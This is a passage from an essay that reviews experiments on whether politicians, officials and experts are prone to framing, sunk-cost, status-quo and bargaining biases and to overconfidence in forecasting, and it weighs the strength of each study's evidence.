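The councillors did worse than the students on the task most like their own work. Vis and Stolwijk asked how much money a town should spend on dealing with people who cause a nuisance, telling some subjects there were 23 such people and others there were 53. Students budgeted more when the number was higher, but councillors didn't, although they agreed when asked directly that the budget should depend on the number. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that setting a budget was routine for the councillors, who answered quickly, while the students had to think about it.

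One puzzle describes a woman who sounds like a feminist. Many people rate it as more likely that she is a bank employee and a feminist than that she is a bank employee, which is impossible because everyone in the first group is also in the second. Councillors made this mistake slightly less often than students, though the difference was only marginally significant. Neither years in office nor responsibility for the relevant policy area made a detectable difference to councillors' answers in any scenario, but many councillors hadn't reported their experience, so the test was weak.

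Researchers often cite another study as evidence about politicians, but it isn't clear who took part. Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007), in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, describe their subjects as elected politicians and conclude that expertise doesn't remove framing effects. The working-paper version adds that the subjects broke the rules of rational choice but seemed more rational than students. Renshon (2015), however, says in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* that the subjects were professors with doctorates in economics. Both descriptions could be true if the professors also held elected office, but people with that training might resist framing for reasons unrelated to politics.

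Elites and students can make decisions differently without one group being more biased. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, ran an experiment with military officers and repeated it with students at a public university. Renshon cites their work as evidence that the two groups make decisions differently. This is a good reason not to treat students as stand-ins for officers, but it doesn't show which group is more rational. To show that, the experiment would need a standard of rational choice that one of the groups could violate, as the disease problem has.

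### Why experts might be more open to framing

In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna and colleagues (2014) gave 30 risky choices, described as gains and as losses, to intelligence agents, college students and older adults who had left college. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. Thirty problems are a better measure than the single question most politicians answered, because one oddly worded item can't produce the whole result.

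The psychologist Valerie Reyna had predicted this from her theory that people remember and use both the exact details of a problem and its gist, the simple point that matters to them. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) explains that people rely more on gist as they grow up, and that adults rely on it more as they gain experience in a field. Some biases should therefore increase with expertise.

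In the disease problem, someone who works from the exact numbers finds that both programmes save 200 people on average, and has no strong reason to prefer either. Someone who works from the gist sees something else:

- **Lives saved.** Programme A saves some people, while programme B might save nobody. It seems better to save some people for certain.
- **Deaths.** Under programme A some people die, while under programme B perhaps nobody does. It seems better to take the chance that nobody dies.

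If this account is right, removing the numbers from the problem should strengthen the framing effect, because only the gist remains. In experiments, it does. This counts against the view that framing effects come from carelessness or poor arithmetic, since subjects who see no numbers have no arithmetic to do.

Reyna thinks that relying on gist is usually a strength, and reports that the biases it produces are often associated with healthier and more adaptive behaviour. An officer might do well by following a rule such as "don't risk the whole force when you can save part of it", because it is quick to apply and doesn't need exact probabilities, which officers rarely have. But whoever writes the briefing can change which rule seems relevant by reporting either how many soldiers a withdrawal would save or how many it would leave behind.

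Her explanation fits the councillors who ignored the number of troublemakers, but not the Dutch politicians, who reacted less strongly than students to gains and losses. If experience generally made people rely more on gist, those politicians should have reacted more strongly. This may be because the Dutch tasks involved lotteries for money, where the numbers are hard to ignore. The intelligence agents may also have differed from the students before they joined their agencies, so the experiment doesn't prove that their work made them more open to framing.

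### Preferring the current policy

Sheffer and colleagues also tested whether people favour a policy because it is already in place. They offered 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens two economic plans, one with 3 percent growth and a 3 percent budget deficit, and the other with 5 percent growth and a 5 percent deficit. Some subjects read that the first plan was current policy, and others that the second was.

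Politicians and citizens were both much more likely to choose a plan when it was described as current policy. Sixty-nine percent of politicians chose the 3 percent plan when it was the current one, but only 34 percent chose it when it was the alternative. The figures for citizens were 68 and 40 percent. The label raised support by 35 points among politicians and 28 among citizens, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

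Sheffer and colleagues write that politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do, but the evidence is weak. Averaged over the two versions, 67 percent of politicians and 64 percent of citizens chose the current plan. Most of the difference came from Canada, where the figures were 76 and 60 percent. Belgian politicians were no more likely to choose the current plan than Belgian citizens. The Canadian sample was also unrepresentative by party. The centre-left New Democrats made up 59 percent of it but held a third of the seats, while the governing Conservatives made up 22 percent and held more than half.

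Choosing the current plan can be reasonable, since changing policy has costs and the effects of an existing policy are easier to know. The experiment shows that politicians favor the status quo, but it can't show how much of that preference is excessive.

In a fourth task, politicians answered more consistently than citizens. The researchers asked whether people would rather have $10 million for a community centre in six months or a larger sum in two years, and raised the larger sum in steps from $11 million to $25 million. Politicians and citizens were about equally patient, typically agreeing to wait once the later sum reached a little over $14 million. But the researchers set aside about half of the citizens' answers as inconsistent, compared with 30 percent of the politicians'. It would be inconsistent, for example, to wait for $14 million but not for $17 million. The politicians may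 simply have paid more attention because an interviewer was in the room.

### The loan programme

Politicians and citizens differed most strikingly in the test of sunk costs. The question described a government that had put $500 million into a small-business loan programme five years earlier, expecting to get it all back. It had recovered either $450 million or $300 million. The programme's department now wanted another $100 million to help struggling borrowers, and projected that it would recover both the shortfall and the new money within a year.

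Eighty-four percent of 382 politicians voted to extend the programme, compared with 71 percent of 4,415 citizens. Politicians were more likely to vote for the extension in every country, by 16 percentage points in Belgium, 15 in Canada and 6 in Israel. A gap remained when the researchers compared politicians with citizens of similar age and the same sex. Sheffer and colleagues concluded that politicians are more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy.

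The figures don't support that conclusion very well. To measure a sunk-cost effect, the researchers would need to compare this programme with a new one that had the same prospects and no past losses, and they didn't include one. They did vary the size of the loss, but a bigger loss didn't increase support:

| Share voting to extend | $50 million short | $200 million short |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 86% | 81% |
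| Citizens | 72% | 70% |

The journal first printed the wrong image for the figure that shows this result. The corrected figure shows that politicians were more willing than the other group to extend the programme, whatever the size of the loss. The larger loss, if anything, made both groups slightly less willing, but neither decrease was statistically significant.

Voting for the extension may also have been the right decision. The department forecasts that spending $100 million will bring back $150 million in the version with a $50 million shortfall and $300 million in the version with a $200 million shortfall. Someone who ignores the past should accept either offer unless he doubts the forecast. If the extension either works as promised or returns nothing, it is worth the money when the chance of success is better than two in three in the first version and better than one in three in the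 second. The larger shortfall therefore comes with a more attractive offer, although it also gives people more reason to distrust the department.

The 13-point gap is best understood as a difference of opinion about a loan programme. Politicians might trust official forecasts more than citizens do, or have more sympathy for government schemes. Sheffer and colleagues found that 81 percent of politicians who opposed government intervention in the economy voted for the extension, compared with 87 percent of those who supported intervention. Both figures are well above the citizens' 71 percent, so ideology probably isn't the main reason, though trust in the forecast remains a possible explanation.

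### Leaders in a losing game

Renshon used real money to test persistence in 77 people from a Harvard programme for senior American officials and military officers, and in 64 Boston-area adults of similar age, sex and education. Many of the officers were colonels or the equivalent, and some were in line for promotion to general or admiral. Renshon concedes that others in the programme may have had jobs more like those of mid-level bureaucrats.

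Each subject controlled half of an imaginary island and had 100 soldiers, worth 10 cents each. On every turn, the subject could stop and keep the value of the remaining soldiers, or send up to 15 of them to capture more land. Anyone who took the whole island would win $200. Renshon set up the game so that players ended every round worse off than they started it, and nobody won the prize. He measured escalation by how many soldiers each person spent.

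Before playing, some subjects imagined that their standing among colleagues was at risk and wrote about how that would feel. Others wrote about gaining status or about a normal day. Renshon expected the threat to make people fight longer.

Among people who had written about a normal day, the leaders and the Boston adults spent about the same amount, so leaders were neither better nor worse at walking away. The threat to status increased spending on average, but the increase was not statistically significant. Its effect seemed to depend on power. Under threat, people with little power spent more than average and powerful people spent less. This pattern was clearer when Renshon measured power by how many people a subject had managed, or by how powerful the subject felt, than when he compared leaders with the Boston adults.

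These results are suggestive, but the groups were small. If the leaders were randomly split into equal groups, only about 26 wrote about losing status. Renshon also couldn't assign people to be powerful, so some other trait that powerful people share may have protected them.

Continuing to play wasn't obviously a mistake either, at least at first. Sending 15 soldiers cost $1.50, which is a good bet for a $200 prize if the chance of winning is better than 0.75 percent. The real chance was very small, but Renshon kept the instructions vague, so players had to learn this by losing. In a separate study using the same game, an attempt to vary sunk costs directly did not change how much people spent. Renshon thinks other parts of the instructions overshadowed this attempt, but there is still little direct evidence that past losses kept people playing.

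The payments were trivial for a colonel, but that is probably not a serious problem. Renshon notes that earlier research found a difference between paying subjects nothing and paying them something, but usually much less between moderate and large sums. His subjects were also fiercely competitive and kept checking each other's results.

### When persistence makes sense

These experiments mostly leave out one reason real leaders have to persist, which is that other people draw conclusions when they give up. Suppose another year of a losing campaign would cost a government 10 and bring an expected gain of 6. On those figures it should withdraw, whatever it has already lost. But suppose withdrawing would also raise the chance of a second rival starting a crisis that costs the government 12 by 50 percentage points. Staying then also avoids an expected loss of 6, so its total benefit is 12, which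 exceeds the cost of 10. An observer might think the government was chasing its losses, although it was counting only future costs and benefits.

A leader's own reputation can have the same effect. A president who ends a war he started admits that he was wrong, and may lose the next election for it. Continuing the war might then be rational for him but bad for his country. This would be an example of the mismatched interests that Jackson and Morelli list among the causes of war, not a bias. Renshon acknowledges that some scholars dispute whether escalation in international politics is irrational.

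Reputation probably doesn't explain the result of the loan experiment. The question didn't suggest that the politicians had supported the original programme, so they had no past decision to defend. Some of them read a version in which an election was a month away and reporters wanted to know how they would vote. If politicians persisted to protect their reputations, this should have increased support for the extension. Support was 81 percent in that version and 86 percent in the other, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

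The island game removed some of the usual reasons for a leader to persist, because players who quit early lost no votes and did not embolden other enemies. But players could still compare results afterwards, and some may have wanted to avoid looking timid. A cleaner test would tell officials that they had approved a project themselves, vary only how much it had already cost, and keep its prospects and the audience the same. If officials gave more support to the project that had already cost more, concern for their reputation would not explain the difference well.

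## Do experienced negotiators bargain as self-interested players should?

The rationalist theory of war is about bargaining, which takes at least two people. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that each side will accept any settlement that leaves it materially better off than fighting. When researchers tested a similar assumption, experienced negotiators departed from it further than students did. This departure is much less clearly a mistake than misjudging a framed choice or a sunk cost, which a person can do alone.

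### The ultimatum game

The usual test is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, say $100, between herself and a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as she suggested. If he refuses, neither gets anything.

Suppose both players care only about their own money, and both know this. The responder will accept $1, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer can work this out, so she offers $1 and keeps $99. Real proposers rarely offer so little. They often offer an even split, and responders usually refuse less than a quarter of the money.

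Experimenters can also ask the responder to name the lowest offer he would accept. There is a deal if the offer is at least that high. The proposer doesn't see this minimum demand before she makes her offer, so a high demand can't raise the offer as an opening bid might, but it can lose him money by preventing a deal. If he demands $31 and she offers $45, he gets $45, just as he would have if he had demanded $1. If she offers $20, he gets nothing, when a demand of $1 would have gotten him $20.

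Proposers are harder to judge, because a high offer doesn't prove that a proposer is generous. Suppose $100 is at stake, six in ten responders reject anything under $50, and the rest will take $1. A proposer who offers $1 keeps $99 four times in ten, an average of about $40, while one who offers $50 always keeps $50. Even a selfish proposer should split the money evenly with these responders.

### How the elites played

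For *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 American policy and business elites with an average of 21 years' experience. Sixty-seven came from government, including former members of the House of Representatives and people from the State Department and the Treasury. Another 27 were senior corporate strategists, and eight worked for think tanks or non-governmental organisations. They compared these elites with 132 college students and 1,007 online workers.

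Everyone played both roles anonymously against people from their own group. The prize was $100, but the researchers paid out for only one game, which they drew at random at the end. (The paper's main text prints the condition for a deal the wrong way round, but the instructions to the players were correct.)

The researchers also measured two traits that should affect bargaining. To measure patience, they had subjects choose 20 times between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60 days. The larger sum rose from $100.17 to $123.07, and a subject's score was the number of times they chose to wait.

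They also played a number-guessing game that tests strategic reasoning, in which the target is the average guess times a multiplier *M*. A player's level is the number of steps she reasons ahead. A level-0 player guesses at random, averaging 50. When *M* is 2/3, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. A player at level *K* picks 50 × *M*<sup>*K*</sup>.

Someone could pick 33 by luck, so each subject played six games with multipliers from 1/4 to 7/4. When the multiplier *M* is 4/3, for instance, a level 1 player guesses 67 and a level 2 player guesses 89. The researchers classified a person as level 2 if at least four of the six guesses were closest to the level 2 guess, and they also counted deeper reasoners as level 2.

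The results come from the paper's *Supplementary Information Appendix*, which uses a larger group of 641 students for patience and strategic reasoning:

| | Elites | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $43 | $39 | $43 |
| Average minimum demand | $31 | $25 | $27 |
| Patient choices, out of 20 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Level 0 | 22% | 53% | 52% |
| Level 1 | 60% | 40% | 45% |
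| Level 2 or higher | 18% | 7% | 3% |

Elites demanded significantly more than students or online workers did. They also offered more than students did, but no more than online workers, so the evidence that elites bargain differently comes mainly from their demands.

The elites' lead in strategic reasoning may not come entirely from skill. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, point out that a player's best guess depends on how they expect the others to guess. Even a strategist as skilled as Henry Kissinger should stop at level 1 if he thinks his opponents are guessing at random. The elites knew they were playing other elites, so they may have expected their opponents to reason more strategically.

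### Why did patient, strategic people demand more?

Patient players should be keener to reach a deal, since the prize lay in the future, and strategic players should see that a high demand gains them nothing. Individual players mostly fitted this pattern. In the combined sample of students and elites, level-1 players demanded about $6 less than level-0 players, and level-2 players about $10 less. Each extra patient choice went with a demand about 50 cents lower. (Among elites alone the differences ran the same way but were not statistically significant.)

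Elites were more patient and had a higher strategic level than students, so they should have demanded less. They instead demanded about $6 more, and the gap grows to about $11 after adjusting for both traits.

LeVeck and colleagues think experience is responsible, because the elites with the longest careers made the highest demands and the highest offers. They draw on models in which people copy whichever strategies have done well. Proposers who don't know what responders will accept play safe and offer close to half. When most offers are that high, a responder who demands $40 loses very little, so others have little reason not to copy him. As such demands spread, responders reject more low offers, and proposers learn to offer more. Selection could have the same effect if unsuccessful bargainers leave the profession.

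Age and experience were closely correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. Once LeVeck and colleagues adjusted for age, the elites no longer demanded more than students. The students were too close in age to show whether age alone raised demands, so the researchers turned to the online workers, who varied in age but mostly had no experience of high-level negotiation. They estimated that a 60-year-old elite demanded about $10 more than a 40-year-old one. Among online workers, the difference between those ages was less than $2.

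This is reasonable evidence that age alone doesn't explain the pattern, although the online workers were 32 on average, so relatively few were as old as the senior elites. It is weaker evidence that negotiators learn to demand more, because nobody followed the same negotiators over time. People who entered government in the 1980s may have been more demanding from the start.

Wealth could also matter, since a rich person gives up little by refusing $20. The researchers found no link between income and demands after adjusting for age, but 62 of the 92 elites who reported an income were in the top bracket of $200,000 or more, which left little variation to test. Because only one game paid out, refusing $20 cost a player just cents on average.

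### Legislators with imaginary money

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, gave the game to 1,109 sitting politicians. The researchers interviewed national and regional legislators in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in person, and surveyed 625 local, county and state politicians in the United States online. The politicians divided an imaginary 1,000 euros, dollars or francs with either a colleague or a citizen.

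The politicians offered 54 percent of the money on average, compared with the 40 to 43 percent that ordinary people offer in other studies. Their offers to citizens averaged 60 percent. Self-interest can't easily explain this, because almost anyone would accept an even split. But the money was imaginary, so the politicians lost nothing by giving it away, and they may have wanted to look generous to voters in front of an interviewer. Sheffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which real stakes made little difference to how people play, but that research did not involve politicians.

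The politicians' minimum demands averaged 25 to 30 percent, which is about what ordinary people demand. No citizens played the same version, so this comparison is rough. When the other player was a colleague, politicians demanded 29 percent from members of their own party and 34 percent from opponents. Both figures are close to the 31 percent that LeVeck's elites demanded from their peers. Together, the two studies are good evidence that elites are no more self-interested than other people in this game, but only LeVeck and colleagues found them to be less self-interested.

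Politicians would accept 171 from a citizen who supported their party but wanted at least 276 from one who supported an opposing party. A player who cared only about money would accept the same amount from either. Politicians were told that the money had nothing to do with politics and that the other player would never know who they were, so they had nothing to gain politically by treating opponents worse. They discriminated about half as much between colleagues as between citizens, though this difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sheffer and colleagues suggest that legislatures teach their members to work with the other side.

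### Strategic reasoning and treaties

The elites' skill at anticipating others may help them cooperate in other settings. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues asked 509 students and 92 American elites, probably including many who played the ultimatum game, how likely they would be to join a trade agreement. Half read that an independent body would punish countries that broke the rules, and the rest read that there would be no formal punishment.

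Among students, enforcement raised the stated likelihood of joining by about 5 percentage points. Level-2 reasoners were about 11 points more likely to join than level-0 reasoners. The level-2 reasoners tended to comment that their decision would influence other countries, while less strategic students thought about what their own country would get. Patience had no detectable effect on joining, although patient students wanted to invite more countries to the talks.

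Elites were about 10 points more willing than students to join a treaty without enforcement. The estimates imply that enforcement raised elites' willingness by only about 2 points, but the sample was too small to show whether elites responded less to enforcement than students did.

The treaty in the question would benefit each member more if others joined and complied, so it made sense to join in order to encourage them. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that strategic people may be more reluctant to cooperate in other situations. Patience, however, should help prevent war. In a model by Leventoglu and Tarar (2008), two states can reach a peaceful agreement through offers and counteroffers as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient.

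### Is it a mistake to refuse a low offer?

Refusing $20 is an error if rationality means earning as much money as possible, but not necessarily if it means pursuing one's own goals consistently. A person can prefer giving up $20 to letting someone else keep $80, and that preference, though unusual in economic theory, would not be a bias.

Some of the high demands may still have been errors. More strategic players demanded less, which suggests that others had not noticed that a high demand couldn't improve the offer they received. Negotiators might be especially prone to this error because opening with a high demand often helps in their work, and they may have carried the habit into the game.

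The refusals could lead to war when one side is much stronger. Suppose again that a territory is worth 100 and that war costs each side 10. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning, it will insist on at least 80, while B's expected gain from fighting is zero, so B should accept any share. But if B refuses anything below 31, like the average elite in the game, the two demands add up to 111, which leaves no bargaining range. With even odds, each side would hold out for 40 anyway, so a minimum of 31 changes nothing. Whether B would really refuse depends on why people turn down low offers.

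One possible explanation is a taste for fairness. A model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt represents this by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of a person's payoff for every dollar by which he is worse off than the other player. Suppose that amount is 80 cents. An offer of $30 that leaves him $40 behind is then worth 30 − 32 = −2 to him, so he refuses it, but he would accept $31.

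This player would not necessarily go to war over a low offer. Refusing in the ultimatum game leaves both players equal, with nothing, but losing a war leaves one side far behind. At the 90 percent odds above, B would most likely end up with −10 while A had 90. If B dislikes falling behind as much as this player does, and doesn't mind being ahead, it would accept as little as about 3 to avoid war. With even odds, two such sides would each accept as little as 31, while selfish ones would insist on at least 40. The range of settlements acceptable to both would therefore widen from 40–60 to about 31–69.

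The danger comes from people who resent an unfair offer and may fight to punish whoever made it. The ultimatum game can't separate this motive from a dislike of inequality. UC San Diego's press release about the experiment, *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, presents the result as evidence that top decision makers care more about fairness than other people do. The paper interprets the result more cautiously. It cites earlier work that found no link between refusing low offers and being generous in other games, and it lists spite among the possible motives.

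Other experiments have measured the taste for fairness more directly, using games that involve no strategy. Dannenberg and Vogt (2010), in *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?*, found that people involved in international climate policy had a considerable aversion to being ahead of others but only a moderate aversion to being behind. An earlier version, *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?* (2007), reported a considerable aversion to both, stronger than among students. Of the two, only the aversion to being behind could explain refusing a low offer.

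People may also refuse in order to protect their reputation. LeVeck and colleagues told the elites that their names would not be in the data. They also argue that veterans have less to prove than newcomers, so concern for reputation shouldn't make demands rise with experience. But in a real dispute, conceding may invite further demands. If B expects a concession to cost it 15 in later disputes, it needs at least 15 now, and the bargaining range shrinks from 80–100 to 80–85. If B expects to lose more than 20, the range disappears, even though B has made no mistake.

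A leader's reputation at home can have a similar effect. Gottfried and Trager, in *A Preference for War*, ran a survey experiment on presidential approval and found that in certain conflicts the public judged a settlement by its fairness. A leader who cared only about popularity would therefore prefer an even split and take risks to avoid anything less. Aggressive rhetoric from the foreign leader made compromise even less rewarding. In the formal model in *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war*, voters who care about fairness can bring about a war even when a peace deal would cost a tenth as much.

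The elites may simply have learned what their peers consider acceptable. A shared norm of equal division can help negotiators, because the bargaining range usually contains many settlements and the norm picks out one. The norm works well when the sides are evenly matched, since an even split then falls inside the range, but it causes trouble when one side is much stronger or the sides disagree about what is fair.

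These motives are hard to tell apart in climate talks. LeVeck and colleagues argue that a concern for equity helps explain why developing countries have resisted agreements that would leave nearly everyone better off. But a refusal in climate talks, unlike one in the ultimatum game, can lead to a better offer. Since 2009, diplomats have set up several institutions to transfer money to developing countries, so holding out may have been good bargaining. Lange, Löschel and Vogt treat equity arguments in these talks as self-interested, and found that negotiators were more likely to credit their own region with good reasons for using them.

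## Are political experts and officials overconfident and resistant to evidence?

Errors in factual beliefs are easier to show than errors in bargaining, where a negotiator who refuses a low offer may simply want something other than money. If an official gives many events, such as coups, a 90 percent chance and far fewer than 90 percent of them happen, he was too sure of himself. Officials are badly overconfident when they answer quickly, and experts often are when they forecast years ahead. Intelligence analysts writing careful short-range forecasts, however, have been underconfident.

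### How to measure overconfidence

Officials tend to express uncertainty in words, which are hard to check. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners put the odds of success at about 30 percent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

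Researchers can test whether experts are overconfident if the experts state their forecasts as numerical probabilities. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten governments a 90 percent chance of falling within a year, and six fall. She is poorly calibrated, because only 60 percent of her 90 percent forecasts came true. A single forecast could not have shown this, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

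Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The analyst's squared error is 0.01 for each government that fell and 0.81 for each that survived, so her score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Although she was right that most of the governments would fall, she would have scored better, at 0.25, if she had answered 50 percent every time.

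If she had said 60 percent every time, she would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.24, but nobody would have learned which governments were in danger. Suppose a colleague gives five of the governments an 80 percent chance of falling, and four do. He gives the other five a 40 percent chance, and two do. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores a better 0.20 because he can partly tell which governments will fall, a skill psychologists call discrimination.

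The Brier score equals the unpredictability of the events, minus discrimination, plus miscalibration. In this example the unpredictability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Discrimination lowers the colleague's score by 0.04, and overconfidence raises the analyst's by 0.09. A person can improve at one skill without improving at the other, so an expert may know more than a novice and still be no better at judging how much she knows.

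### Experts who lost to a simple rule

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts divided their confidence among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

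The experts made some 28,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that, on average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all of the experts.

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs applied a favourite idea to many problems, often called outcomes certain or impossible, and did worse than random guessing. Foxes drew on a variety of sources and were much less sure of themselves. They beat random guessing, and sometimes the simple rule, but not by much.

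Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own fields, according to Tetlock's summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. If overconfidence came only from ignorance, they should have done better in those fields. One plausible explanation is that experts can find more facts to support a favourite theory.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for a random guesser. Tetlock had left out questions he considered dumb, and experts would presumably have beaten chance easily on those. The study also gave participants little reason to do their best. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues acknowledge in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that there was no competition with public winners and losers, and that Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take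 part.

### Analysts who were too cautious

Canadian intelligence analysts did far better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made for their government between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave the forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts later determined what had happened.

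Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50/50, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident about difficult questions and about those that mattered most to policy makers.

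Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but they were just as underconfident. Experience seems to have improved their knowledge but not their ability to judge how reliable it was.

Because the error was consistent, Mandel and Barnes could correct it after the fact. They replaced each probability *f* with *f*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*f*<sup>*a*</sup> + (1 − *f*)<sup>*a*</sup>), which pushes it away from 50 percent when *a* is greater than 1. The best value of *a* was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75 percent into one of about 92 percent. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But Mandel and Barnes chose *a* to fit these forecasts, so the correction might work less well on new ones.

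They also had to leave out many forecasts, because about 16 percent used words too vague to translate into numbers and about a fifth of the rest had unclear outcomes. Counting the vague forecasts as 50/50 guesses would have raised the Brier score only to 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a later study of forecasts expressed in words, again found good accuracy and underconfidence.

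It is less clear that the Canadians were better forecasters than Tetlock's experts. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while the 2005 study's worst results came from forecasts that often looked five years ahead or more. The analysts also had to defend their forecasts to managers. And many of their questions may have been easy, since over half of their forecasts were almost perfect. Easy questions improve Brier scores, just as a weather forecaster in Phoenix will score better than an equally skilled one in St. Louis, where the weather varies more.

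A forecaster can also have a good average record despite a disastrous mistake. Tetlock and Mellers imagine an analyst whose only error was failing to predict the start of World War III.

### What training, teams and selection add

From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence community's research agency ran a tournament in which five research groups competed to forecast events such as naval clashes in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its forecasters were volunteers, so the results show how much people can improve but don't measure how well officials forecast.

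The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions. Tetlock and colleagues report that training in avoiding cognitive biases improved accuracy by about 10 percent. Working in teams or prediction markets, where people could learn from one another, improved it by roughly another 10 percent compared with working alone. Better recruitment and retention of skilled forecasters accounted for about 10 percent of the project's advantage over its rivals.

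Better ways of combining forecasts produced the largest gain, about 35 percent over a simple average. The project's method moved the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. If several people each think an event is 70 percent likely, based on different evidence, their combined evidence justifies a forecast above 70 percent.

Each year the project also moved its top 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams. The accuracy of these "superforecasters" didn't fall the following year, which suggests they weren't merely lucky. Some of their success may have come from the teams or from the encouragement of being labelled super, and Tetlock and colleagues say they have not yet separated these effects from ability. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of 743 tournament participants, accurate forecasters tended to be more open-minded and to have greater cognitive ability and more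 political knowledge.

Tetlock writes that the project's forecasts were reportedly 30 percent better than those of intelligence officers with access to classified information. The tournament selected people for accuracy and scored their forecasts. Politics seldom does either, and competition for office may even favour overconfident people.

### Two thousand national security officials

The largest study of officials' own judgments is Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), which surveyed 1,894 people at four military colleges in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other departments. More than 90 percent of most classes took part, so the results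 don't come from a self-selected minority.

Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The overconfidence appeared in all nineteen classes, among men and women, soldiers and civilians, and it was worse for forecasts than for facts.

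The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Sixty-eight percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything, and 96 percent would have done better by being less certain about every answer. The statements they thought more likely to be true usually were, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

Friedman compared the officials with 775 online workers who took one of the same surveys, and with volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, who answered different questions:

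| Stated chance | True for officials | True for online workers | True for Good Judgment volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The comparison with online workers is more informative because it suggests that a career in national security had done little to make people better calibrated. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Friedman says he has found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

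The exact size of the gap depends on which questions Friedman chose, because even sensible people would look overconfident if many of the answers were surprising. He used more than 250 questions and found similar results for almost any subset of them, which reduces this concern, but no set of questions can represent everything an official has to judge.

Another of his experiments avoids this problem. He asked some officials to estimate the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others to estimate the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent, however hard the question is. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110 percent. Officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they were given, perhaps because it is easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false.

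Brief training helped slightly. Friedman randomly chose some officials to spend about two minutes reading a warning that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of their results. These officials averaged a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. They still scored worse than they would have by always answering 50 percent. Each official took only one survey, so the effect may not have lasted.

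Such warnings could also do harm if analysts are already too cautious. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock worry that warning analysts about overconfidence will mostly make them underconfident. The warning that suits the officials in Friedman's survey would have made the Canadian forecasts worse.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to questions that other people had chosen, and few could have been experts on every topic. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and knew that managers would review their work. Friedman describes his results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later judgments and leaders often decide quickly, without much analysis.

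### Do numbers make officials reckless?

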